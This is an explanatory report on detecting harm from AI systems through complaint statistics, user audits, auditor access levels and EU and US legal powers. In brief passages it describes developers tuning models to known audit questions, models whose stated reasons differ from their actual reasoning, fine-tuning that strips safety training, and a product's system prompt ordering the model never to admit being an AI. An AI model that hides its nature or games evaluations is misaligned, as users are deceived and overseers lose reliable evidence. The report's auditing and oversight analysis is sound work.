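A hypothetical gambler starts with €1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from someone over 50. The odds are set so that the gambler breaks even on average if that group sends exactly 35% of reports, and cannot expect a profit if it sends fewer. If the €1 grows to €10, the group is probably sending more than 35%. If the regulator raises an alarm at €10, the chance of it ever raising a false one is at most 10%, however often it checks. A regulator watching 29 groups at once, with one gambler for each, has to wait until a gambler reaches €290 to keep the overall chance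 of a false alarm to at most 10%.

This limit covers only false alarms about the share of reports, so a wrong assumption about who is more willing to report could still mislead the regulator. The test also requires data on the make-up of the whole population. For a hiring tool, that includes the ages of applicants who never complained. Employers may have that information, but a charity collecting reports would not.

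### How the test performed

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried the test on real reports about COVID-19 vaccines. Patients can report side effects to VAERS, a national database run by the American authorities, and manufacturers and health workers must report some of them. Researchers now know that the vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men.

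The test processed the myocarditis reports in order of arrival and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. With the alarm set at twice a group's expected share, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With the alarm set at three times the expected share, it flagged them after 80 and 302 reports, respectively. Researchers established this pattern only in later studies, so the test might have revealed it sooner.

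This was a fairly easy problem, though, because the researchers knew which side effect to look for, the differences between groups were large, and the database had existed for decades. No AI system has a comparable public database.

The second experiment used American mortgage applications from 2019. Earlier research had found large racial disparities in approvals, even among people in similar financial positions. Dai and colleagues selected applications made to three of the largest lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by sex, race and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income. The loan decisions were real, but nobody had collected complaints about them, so the researchers simulated complaints under three assumptions about who would make them.

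| Who reports a refusal | Alarm at 1.2 times expected share: reports needed | True relative risk of first group found | Alarm at 1.8 times expected share: reports needed | True relative risk of first group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with sound finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

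These figures are averages over 100 runs of the betting version, which detected groups that did face a much higher risk, even when most reports came from people whom the lender had more reason to refuse. But a higher alarm level required many times more reports. Few complaint schemes would receive 16,000 reports about one lender, so a regulator might have to choose a lower level and accept weaker evidence.

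The other versions did worse in some conditions. With the alarm set at 1.6 and mostly weaker applicants reporting, a faster but less rigorous version stopped after an average of 271 reports and picked out groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 times that of everyone else. A more cautious version raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of its 100 runs when the alarm was set at 1.8 and mostly sound applicants reported.

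In the simulation where everyone complains, one group sent 2.3 times as many reports per case of harm as the average, although its members were no more inclined to complain than anyone else. They had more refusals of other kinds and reported those too. The same could happen in hiring, because job applicants usually cannot tell an unfair rejection from a fair one. If older applicants were less qualified on average for a certain job, they could send more reports even if the tool treated them fairly. An assumed limit of 1.25 on readiness to report could then easily be wrong.

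Even a correct alarm would not show why a group fares worse. A lender might have had other reasons for refusing people with low debts, and only its files would show whether those reasons were genuine.

### The people who don't report

The same formula shows how harm can disappear from the reports. If older applicants face twice the average risk of harm but are half as likely as average to report it, their share of reports will match their share of applicants, and the regulator will see nothing unusual.

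Research on existing reporting systems has found that groups often differ in which problems they report and how often they report them. In Grittner and Johnson's study of workplace safety, complaints fell while injuries rose, so a regulator that took the fall as a sign of improving safety would have sent its inspectors elsewhere.

Regulators can correct for some of this if they have information from outside the scheme. They could, for example, interview a random sample of refused loan applicants and examine their files. If 30% of the younger applicants with good grounds for complaint had reported the refusal but only 15% of the older ones had, regulators should give each older person's report twice the weight. This would be expensive and would work badly for people who do not know that a system has affected them.

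A large number of reports can also mislead, because an organised group can flood a scheme with complaints about a company it dislikes. AI tools that write complaints make this easier.

### What users find when they go looking

Most people report a fault only if they happen to come across it, but some researchers have asked users to search for faults. In the largest part of the *WeAudit* study (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students at an American university had 40 minutes to look for harmful behaviour in Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. The students filed 164 reports explaining what they had seen, who it might harm and what a better result would look like.

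Comparing results helped users most. One student saw nothing wrong with the program's pictures of "Pakistani people" until they compared them with its pictures of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. About three-quarters of the reports compared the results of different requests. Users of a chatbot or image program can do this because they can repeat a request as often as they like, but a job applicant assessed by an AI system gets one result and has nothing to compare it with.

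The students also tended to look for harm to the same groups. Of the 205 labels they used for affected groups, 37% concerned race and 32% gender. Nobody filed a report that combined age with income, for instance. Students who looked at more of the researchers' examples filed reports at a higher rate, but many of those reports were close variations on the examples. A regulator that counted the reports might conclude that the program had few faults affecting older people, even though hardly any students had checked for such faults.

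Deng and colleagues then paid 84 people online to review the reports. On average, about 80% of reviewers said they could understand why the student considered the images harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the problem but most reviewers did not. The researchers suspect that these students belonged to minorities that few of the reviewers shared. A scheme that discarded reports without majority support could therefore lose some of the most valuable ones.

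Ten people who work on AI systems in industry read the reports and said they could use them. That is weaker evidence than a repaired product, and the students were not typical of the public. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach in which AI agents suggest requests to try, point out possible failures and draft the report for a human to review. This could lead people to search beyond the most familiar kinds of bias, provided the agents do not overlook the same problems people do.

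### What doctors reported about AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang et al., 2025) studied written feedback from doctors in a large American hospital system that used one. The doctors could comment on each set of notes in the app, so reporting a mistake took very little effort.

In a study of 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025, only 55 of the doctors sent written comments. Their comments covered 467 appointments, fewer than 1% of the total, and one doctor sent 151 of them.

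Of the 390 comments that did concern safety, 72 (18.5%) were about medication, including wrong drug names and doses. In other cases, the scribe had recorded illnesses the patient did not have or confused who had said what. Such errors could harm a patient if another doctor later relied on the notes.

Another 17.2% of the safety comments concerned sleep medicine, but they seem to come from one sleep specialist who sent a lot of feedback. Nobody can tell from the comments whether the scribe makes more mistakes in sleep clinics or whether other specialists corrected its mistakes without reporting them.

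For the same reason, the hospital could not conclude that the scribe made mistakes in only 1% of appointments. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. To measure that, the hospital would have to compare the notes from a random sample of appointments with what people said.

The reports also came from users rather than from the patients whom the mistakes could harm. A good scheme would take reports from both, because a doctor can recognise a wrong dose more reliably than most patients, while a patient knows best whether they really have a condition listed in their notes.

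### What reports can and cannot establish

A single report can prove that a fault exists if someone can check the report. If an AI scribe writes 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15, a recording of the appointment confirms the error, and the hospital can warn its staff the same day. Many reports of the same mistake would also show that it recurs.

Reports alone cannot show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people noticed it and didn't report it. A lack of reports does not prove that a system is safe, particularly if the people at risk cannot see the fault or are afraid to complain. An unusually high share of reports from one group is evidence of unequal harm only if somebody can justify an assumption about how readily that group reports faults. A pattern of reports is therefore better grounds for opening an inquiry than for imposing a fine.

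Users are likely to be the first to notice a fault they can recognise, such as ChatGPT's flattery. Companies can be the first to notice a change in how people use a system, if they are willing to look for it. A regulator will rarely be first, but it can collect reports about several companies' products and demand figures that the people reporting do not have. For example, if people over 50 sent 35% of the complaints about a hiring tool, the regulator could ask employers how many applicants were over 50 and ask the provider how the tool had scored them.

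## Who can get at the evidence inside a system

What people can prove about an AI system depends on how much of it the law lets them examine. A regulator can usually make a hiring-software company explain how its tool scored people over 50, but a union or charity generally cannot. A rejected applicant can insist on a partial answer, but only about herself.

### Three levels of access

A checker may see a system's outputs only, the records, data and documents that surround it, or the model itself.

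A checker with black-box access can only feed inputs to a system and study its outputs. This is enough to prove that a fault exists. If two CVs differ only in graduation year and a hiring system gives the one with the earlier year a lower score, the system is responding to that year. But nobody can try every possible CV, so outputs alone cannot prove that a system has no faults, and they reveal little about what causes the faults it has.

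The training data, the provider's test reports, the employer's settings and the logs of past decisions can show whom a fault affected and what the company knew. If a test report from March recorded lower scores for older applicants and the company released the tool unchanged in April, running test CVs through the tool would not reveal that the company knew about the lower scores before release. But documents can be incomplete or describe a version that is no longer in use.

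A checker with white-box access, which means access to the model itself, can examine and alter its internal calculations. For example, a model that assesses CVs can work out an applicant's age from a graduation year, even if the date of birth has been deleted. To test for this, a checker could train a simple program to guess applicants' ages from the model's internal activity. If the guesses were no better than chance, that would be strong evidence that the model does not sort people by age. If they were accurate, the model would hold the information, though it might not be using it.

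### Are outputs enough?

The best-known case against relying on outputs is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, developers who invited outside auditors to examine their leading models mostly let them see only outputs. Casper and colleagues objected that the results of such audits depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't help much, because a language model's stated reasons often differ from how it reached its answer.

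Access to the model makes the search for faults more efficient. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output furthest in a harmful direction, instead of guessing. An auditor who can retrain the model can also look for abilities that the developer tried to remove, because retraining on a few harmful examples can undo much of its safety training. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet analyse a large model's workings thoroughly.

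Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least get access to a system's outputs. An output definitely comes from the system, whereas people can argue about what a line of code or a design document implies. The same test also works on products built in different ways, and after the provider retrains the model. They accepted that auditors can't learn from outputs what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, but they thought that access to the whole development process was often unnecessary.

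The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both imply that a regulator with 200 hiring tools to supervise should test the outputs of many of them, then inspect the internals of the few that look suspicious.

Research published in 2026 focuses more on who holds which evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a middle level of access, typical of a business that uses another company's model. The business has the logs, the instructions given to the model and the records of what it did, but not the model or its training data. An outside regulator called in after an incident typically starts with less. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that company engineers have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. Users' reports therefore remain useful even when auditors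 can examine the model.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output, so anyone with enough computing power can examine those models. Access to other models had changed little since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders' access to the most advanced systems was still at the developer's discretion and often limited to outputs.

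### How many applications a test needs

Suppose employers using a hiring tool interview 10% of younger applicants but only 8% of equally qualified applicants over 50. A tester who cannot see the tool's scores sends matching applications for both groups and counts the invitations.

The number required depends on how much error the tester will tolerate. By convention, the test should wrongly report a difference only one time in 20 when there is none (5% significance), and should find a real gap of this size four times in five (80% power). The standard formula then gives:

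applications per group = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,200

The 7.85 comes from the two error rates, the part in brackets reflects how much chance affects the results, and 0.02 is the gap between 10% and 8%. The tester would send about 6,400 applications in total and expect roughly 320 interviews for the younger group and 257 for the older one. A larger bias is much easier to detect. If employers interviewed only 5% of older applicants, the tester would need about 430 applications per group.

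No single applicant could test for hiring discrimination on a large scale, but researchers have. The economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), they reported that applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. A union could instead pool its members' real applications, though it would have to allow for differences in the members' experience. A regulator could simply ask the provider for the scores of 100,000 real applicants.

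Testers who could see the scores would also need fewer applications. Most of the 6,400 are needed because getting an interview depends on the recruiter, the competition and luck as well as on the tool. If the tool always gives the same CV the same score, a few hundred pairs of CVs could show how much it marks down older graduates across different jobs. Applicants and most outside testers see only what an employer did with the output, so they have less access than the minimum that Cen and Alur recommend.

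Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the law presumes a tool to be fair, the tester has to collect enough evidence to show otherwise. If the law required providers to show that any gap was below a fixed limit, the providers would have to collect the evidence. The error rate also matters, because an authority that tested 100 perfectly fair tools at 5% significance would expect to flag about five wrongly.

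### What regulators can demand

National market surveillance authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and data sets, and its source code if those prove insufficient. In the European Commission's text of Article 74, they can also obtain access remotely and use some of their general powers over products at a distance, including the power to acquire samples under a false identity. An inspector could pose as an employer, subscribe to a hiring tool and submit test CVs, so the provider could not prepare for the test.

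Article 74 mentions source code but not weights. This could be a serious gap, because two models with identical code but different weights can rank applicants differently. An authority that needed the weights would have to rely on its general powers, and the provider might dispute that those powers cover them.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have less direct access. Under the original Article 77, they could request documents about the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, they have had to request them through that authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists this among the safeguards that the amending law "weakens or complicates". An equality body investigating the hiring tool now depends on the market surveillance authority's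 staff and priorities.

The change also helps equality bodies, because the new wording covers information as well as documents and no longer limits requests to the listed high-risk uses. According to the amending law's preamble, on EUR-Lex, the authority should respond without undue delay, and equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system breaks equality law, the body can ask for a technical test. The market surveillance authority must then organise one within a reasonable time and involve the body closely, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*.

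The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises, such as products built by the developer of the underlying model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* sets out what its officials may do during an inspection:

- enter the company's premises in the Union;
- examine and copy its records, in whatever form it keeps them;
- question staff and record their answers;
- seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires.

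If a company resists an inspection, national authorities must help the AI Office, using the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot demand the office's case file. Apart from inspections, the office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and keep relevant data. A company may decline a "simple request" for information from the office but can be fined for a misleading reply.

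For general-purpose models, the European Commission normally starts by requesting documents under *Article 91*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or have independent experts do so.

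Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask in such an evaluation for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This addresses the problem of developers learning the test questions, which Casper and colleagues raised two years earlier.

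On paper, the Commission can see almost everything inside a general-purpose model, but affected people benefit only indirectly. Article 75a lets the AI Office use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an applicant suing for age discrimination could not count on getting evidence from the Office's files.

American regulators have no comparable general right to inspect AI systems. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can subpoena an employer's records during an investigation. For most kinds of discrimination it needs a formal charge first, but it can investigate suspected age discrimination without one.

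### What one person can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month and free of charge. The rejected applicant could ask the insurance firm for her score, her rank and whatever the tool extracted from her CV. That might be enough to reveal the misread Portuguese qualification.

Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision of the kind covered by Article 22. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit inadequate. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

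The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula, which she could not understand, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

An explanation of that kind could give the applicant good evidence of age bias, for example if she learned that graduating in 2011 instead of 1996 would have moved her from 310th place to 35th. But the firm would choose which changes to describe, and it might tell her only that another accounting certificate would have helped.

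The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court therefore decides whether to grant access, though the person may still never see the information.

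None of this lets her see other applicants' data. Her claim to an explanation under Article 15 is also much weaker if the firm can show that its recruiter made a real decision.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers have shown that people can achieve much more with Article 15 when they act together. Several Uber and Ola drivers took the ride-hailing companies to court in Amsterdam, supported by a British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Some wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Others wanted the data behind their pay, their ratings and the rides they were offered.

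In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers, after a lower court had rejected many of their claims. Uber said that employees reviewed the fraud decisions, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic. It also treated ride allocation and fare setting as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. Ola had to disclose how it used drivers' data to produce fraud scores and earnings profiles. Both companies argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help fraudsters, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the information entirely.

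In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two of the drivers the explanation they were owed.

The companies had also argued that drivers were abusing their right of access because they wanted to pool the data and use it in disputes over working conditions, but the lower court rejected that argument in 2021. A union can therefore ask members to request their own records and then compare them, which gives affected people some of the overview they lack individually. This is easier for drivers, who work for the same company for months and can find one another, than for rejected job applicants, who would first need to know who else had applied.

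### What researchers can demand

Researchers have a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act provides two routes:

- Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can study data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and how many people viewed them.
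- Vetted researchers can request data that is not public, such as records of how a recommendation system behaves, to study systemic risks in the EU.

Researchers who want non-public data apply to the national authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. If the authority in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for this procedure took effect on 29 October 2025 and require platforms to publish an overview of the data they can provide, so that researchers know what to ask for.

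The public-data route is older, but researchers have had trouble using it. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three grounds was that X obstructed researchers, partly through terms of service that forbade them to collect public data automatically. The fine shows that a regulator can enforce researchers' rights, but it came two years after the Commission opened its investigation.

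Article 40 doesn't cover a hiring tool sold to employers. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no equivalent access, and proposed adding it at least for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments did not add it. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office can prompt a request for information about a general-purpose model, but other researchers still need the company's consent.

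### Testing without permission

Outsiders who cannot demand access can still test products open to the public, unless the terms of service forbid it. Many companies prohibit automated queries, false accounts or attempts to bypass a system's safeguards, all of which a tester may need. A company that objects can close the tester's account, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data volunteers had donated.

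American researchers once also risked prosecution under the federal computer crime law. A group that wanted to create false profiles on recruitment websites to test them for discrimination challenged the law, and in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal court held that merely breaking a website's terms of service in this way would not violate it. A company can still sue for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting people who test AI systems for bias and other harms from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks. It reasoned that the main source of testers' difficulties was companies' control over their own platforms, not the ban.

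*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating people who find faults in AI systems more like those who find security holes in software. Testers would follow rules of good conduct and file reports in a standard format. Companies would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to punish testers who follow the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to every company whose product might have the same flaw, because one trick can often defeat the safeguards of several companies' models.

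A company that promises to protect good-faith research could withdraw the promise, or define good faith so narrowly that embarrassing research falls outside it. Protection written into law would be more dependable, but it would need conditions so that someone stealing users' data couldn't claim it by posing as a researcher. Neither protection would give testers new access, so both would help someone probing a chatbot far more than someone studying a hiring tool that only employers can log in to.

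### Hidden instructions

A single document can explain behaviour that would take thousands of tests to detect. Most products built on a language model use a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer writes and users normally cannot see. If a hiring tool's prompt included the words "prefer recent graduates", anyone who read it would know at once where to look for age bias.

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. They classified each instruction as protecting users or working against them, under eight headings such as privacy, truthfulness and manipulation. Nearly every product had at least one protective instruction, but only 24% had protections under all eight headings. About 40% had at least one instruction that worked against users. One product's prompt had the instruction "NEVER say you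 are an AI language model or an assistant." Another directed the model to use people's information in its answers without revealing that it was.

Lin and colleagues call their method "user-centric" because it judges prompts by users' interests. But experts, not users, carry out the audits, with help from language models, and they can't start without the prompt. The researchers propose that developers who keep their prompts secret submit them to independent auditors, who would publish only whether a product had passed.

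A prompt is also limited evidence of how a model behaves, because the model may ignore an instruction or behave well without one. Some of the audit's classifications are debatable too. It counts an instruction never to discuss emotional topics as harmful, but the maker of a programming assistant might think it sensible. Testing the outputs as well as reading the prompt would show whether a bad instruction has any effect.

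### What a court can order

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that a data request or an outside test would not. In American civil cases, each side can demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute, including the other side's internal emails. In July 2025 the judge in the Workday case ordered the company to identify the customers that had turned on certain AI features for screening candidates. Few applicants could otherwise have found out which employers had used those features.

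European job applicants generally get less evidence. Galina Meister, a software developer in her forties, born in Russia, was rejected twice by a German company without an interview. She suspected discrimination and wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else, and why. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave her no right to that information. But a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination, which could help shift the burden of proof to the employer. The disclosure rules in the new Product Liability Directive do not apply to discrimination cases like hers.

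Courts can also order an AI company to hand over extensive records. In the copyright suits by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and that disclosure would invade its users' privacy. Another judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers could afford years of litigation to obtain the order, and the users whose conversations it covered were not parties to the case.

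### Secrecy, privacy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A competitor could copy a hiring tool from its design documents, and applicants who knew exactly how it scored CVs could tailor theirs to it. Training data and logs contain information about people who never agreed to let an auditor read it. Criminals who stole a powerful model's weights could run it without its safeguards.

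These are strong objections to publishing the evidence, but weaker ones to showing it to a few people under controlled conditions. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do that. Auditors can send tests to the company's servers and receive the results without being able to copy the model. They can also work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, even though those employees often move to competitors.

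Remote access still carries some risk, because someone can reconstruct part of a model from a series of carefully chosen results. That risk deserves more weight for the most capable models than for software that ranks accounts clerks.

The European Commission uses similar precautions when it shows a company the evidence against it, which may include other firms' secrets. Under its July 2026 rules for model providers, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and they cannot share it with their client. Rijo reports that draft rules for AI systems follow the same approach. A court or authority could let an applicant's expert examine a hiring tool on similar terms.

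Privacy is the hardest of the three to settle this way because the people in the records take no part in the negotiation between company and checker. An authority can often avoid the problem by asking for totals. To find out whether a tool marks down older applicants, it needs all applicants' ages, qualifications and scores, but not their names or covering letters.

The table shows what each group can normally see in December 2026, or will be able to see once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

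| Who is checking | Outputs | Records, data and documents | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Their own result, plus any product open to the public | Their own data, and an explanation of some automated decisions | No |
| Deployer | Yes | Its own logs and settings, and the provider's instructions for use | Rarely |
| Outside researcher | Products open to the public, subject to their terms | Data from the largest platforms; otherwise only with consent | Only with consent or if the weights are public |
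| Litigant | What the court orders | What the court orders, usually more in the United States | Possible under a confidentiality order |
| Equality body | Can request a technical test | Through the market surveillance authority | No direct access under the AI Act |
| Market surveillance authority | Yes, including under a false identity | Full access for high-risk systems, as far as its tasks require | Source code if other checks fall short; weights uncertain |
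| AI Office, for AI systems it supervises | Yes | Yes, including by inspecting premises | Can order access to the system |
| Commission, for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the weights, if the evaluation requires it |

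## Whether complaints to regulators lead to action

A person who has no right to examine a hiring tool can complain to an authority that has that right. Complaining is usually free and doesn't require a lawyer. Whether the complaint leads to action depends on what the law requires the authority to do and on practical matters, such as whether the complaint reaches the right office.

### What an authority owes the person who complains

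Almost anyone can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that organisations as well as individuals can do so, which means a union could complain about a hiring tool without first finding a rejected applicant. The authority only has to take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under procedures that, in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, the authorities set up themselves.

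This approach comes from product safety law. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 requires authorities to choose their checks according to risk, considering the hazard, the company's past record and consumer complaints. A complaint about the ranking tool might move it from fortieth place to tenth on an authority's list. An authority with enough staff for only five checks that year would not inspect the tool, but would still comply with Article 85.

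Under Article 77 of the GDPR, a person can complain to the data protection authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach happened. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell her the result. Under Article 78, she can go to court if she disagrees with the decision, or if the authority fails to handle the complaint or tells her nothing for three months.

| | AI Act, Article 85 | GDPR, Articles 77 and 78 |
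|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | A person whose own data is at issue, or a non-profit acting for them |
| What the authority must do | Take the complaint into account | Investigate as far as is appropriate |
| What it must tell the complainant | Nothing specified in the Act | Progress or outcome within three months |
| Going to court if the authority does nothing | Only if national law allows it | Yes |
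| Going to court over the authority's decision | Only if national law allows it | Yes |

The rejected applicant could complain under the GDPR today, because the tool processed her personal data. But a data protection authority would examine how the insurance firm used that data, not whether the tool meets the AI Act's standards for accuracy or testing. The authority could also meet the three-month rule just by sending her a letter saying that the case is still open.

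### What the courts have added

In December 2023, on the same day as its judgment on SCHUFA's credit scores, the EU Court of Justice decided a second case about the agency. A court had released two Germans from their remaining debts after insolvency. The official register deleted records of such releases after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years, which could make it harder to get a loan or rent a flat. Both people complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who found nothing unlawful.

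When the two complainants sued, the commissioner argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a court could check only that the authority had dealt with it, not whether its answer was right. The Court of Justice disagreed and held that national courts must fully review the facts and the law. It also ruled that SCHUFA could not keep the entries for longer than the public register did. While the case was pending, SCHUFA had cut the period to six months for everyone. The complaints therefore contributed to a general change even though the regulator had rejected them, but only because the complainants went to court.

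In September 2024, the Court set a limit in *Land Hessen*, holding that an authority that finds a breach does not have to impose a fine or use any other corrective power if doing so is not necessary to put things right. It may not be necessary when the organisation has already ended the breach and made sure that it will not happen again. In that case, an employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The customer complained to the same Hessian authority and wanted it to fine the bank.

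Suppose a data protection authority accepted the insurance firm's claim that a recruiter, not the software, had rejected the applicant. After the SCHUFA ruling, a court could look at the evidence and decide otherwise. But if the authority found a breach and the firm had already started having people read the low-ranked applications, the applicant probably could not force the authority to impose a fine. Authorities are therefore free to settle minor cases sensibly, but also to be lenient. Courts can still check whether an authority has stayed within its discretion.

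Article 78 can also help when an authority doesn't decide. In January 2019 noyb, a campaign group based in Vienna, complained that Spotify had not fully answered a request for personal data. The case went to the Swedish authority, and noyb eventually sued it for failing to decide. In June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million. The authority had also been examining Spotify's general practice, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the decision. The case took more than four years, and few individuals would have pursued it that long.

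### How complaints end

The rules for high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect, so data protection complaints are the closest guide to how regulators will handle complaints about these systems.

In January 2025 noyb calculated that, on average, 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. The data came from the authorities, but noyb, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, chose fines as the measure. Complainants often need something other than a fine. A company may correct a record after one letter from an authority, and the applicant would rather have somebody read her CV than see the insurance firm fined. The figure therefore understates how often complaints help, but it doesn't show by how much.

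Authorities prefer to count the cases they close. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, reported about 11,100 new cases and about 10,500 closed cases in 2024. A case can close with anything from the deletion of a record to a letter explaining that the law does not apply. Neither noyb's figure nor the Irish one shows how often the organisation changed what it was doing, which is what matters most to a complainant.

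The duty to deal with every complaint also takes time from other work. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed authorities' staff for a 2024 report and found that the volume of complaints left many authorities with little time for their own investigations. This is the best argument for the AI Act's looser wording. An authority that doesn't have to investigate 500 letters can spend those months testing one widely used hiring tool, which might help far more people. The argument holds only if the authority carries out the test, and Article 85 gives complainants no way to insist on it.

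Cross-border complaints take longest, because authorities in several countries have to cooperate. An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 will normally give the lead authority 15 months to investigate and propose a decision, with extra time for complex cases, but it does not apply until April 2027. Fifteen months would be faster than the Spotify case, but still far too slow for someone seeking an interview for a particular job.

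Even a decision in the complainant's favour may not change anything. France's data protection authority received complaints about the face recognition company Clearview AI from May 2020. It ordered the company to stop collecting photographs of people in France, fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying. Clearview is based in the United States and has no office in the EU, so European authorities struggle to collect the money or enforce the order. Acting against an insurer with offices and customers in France would be much easier.

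### Rules without an authority

People also need a regulator to complain to. When the AI Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, including a duty to label certain manipulated images and videos, Denmark had not decided who would supervise them. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., explains that the previous government had introduced a bill to set up the supervision, but it lapsed because of the March election. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill in the next parliamentary year.

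Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who discovered an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A business federation also objected, saying that companies could not delay compliance until the next parliamentary year and needed an authority to advise them. A Dane who appeared in such a deepfake might still complain to the data protection authority, but someone who was only deceived by it would have no grounds to.

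A year after the deadline of 2 August 2025, other countries were also late in appointing a market surveillance authority. Until a country appoints one, its residents cannot use their right to complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act in their own country.

The AI Office in Brussels supervises hiring tools from companies that also developed the underlying model. Article 85 still refers only to "the relevant market surveillance authority", according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Since the AI Office has the powers of such an authority for these tools, complaints about them should logically go there. But an applicant would have to know who developed the underlying model to know where to complain, and employers rarely tell rejected applicants this. If she wrote to her national authority instead, it could only ask the AI Office to act.

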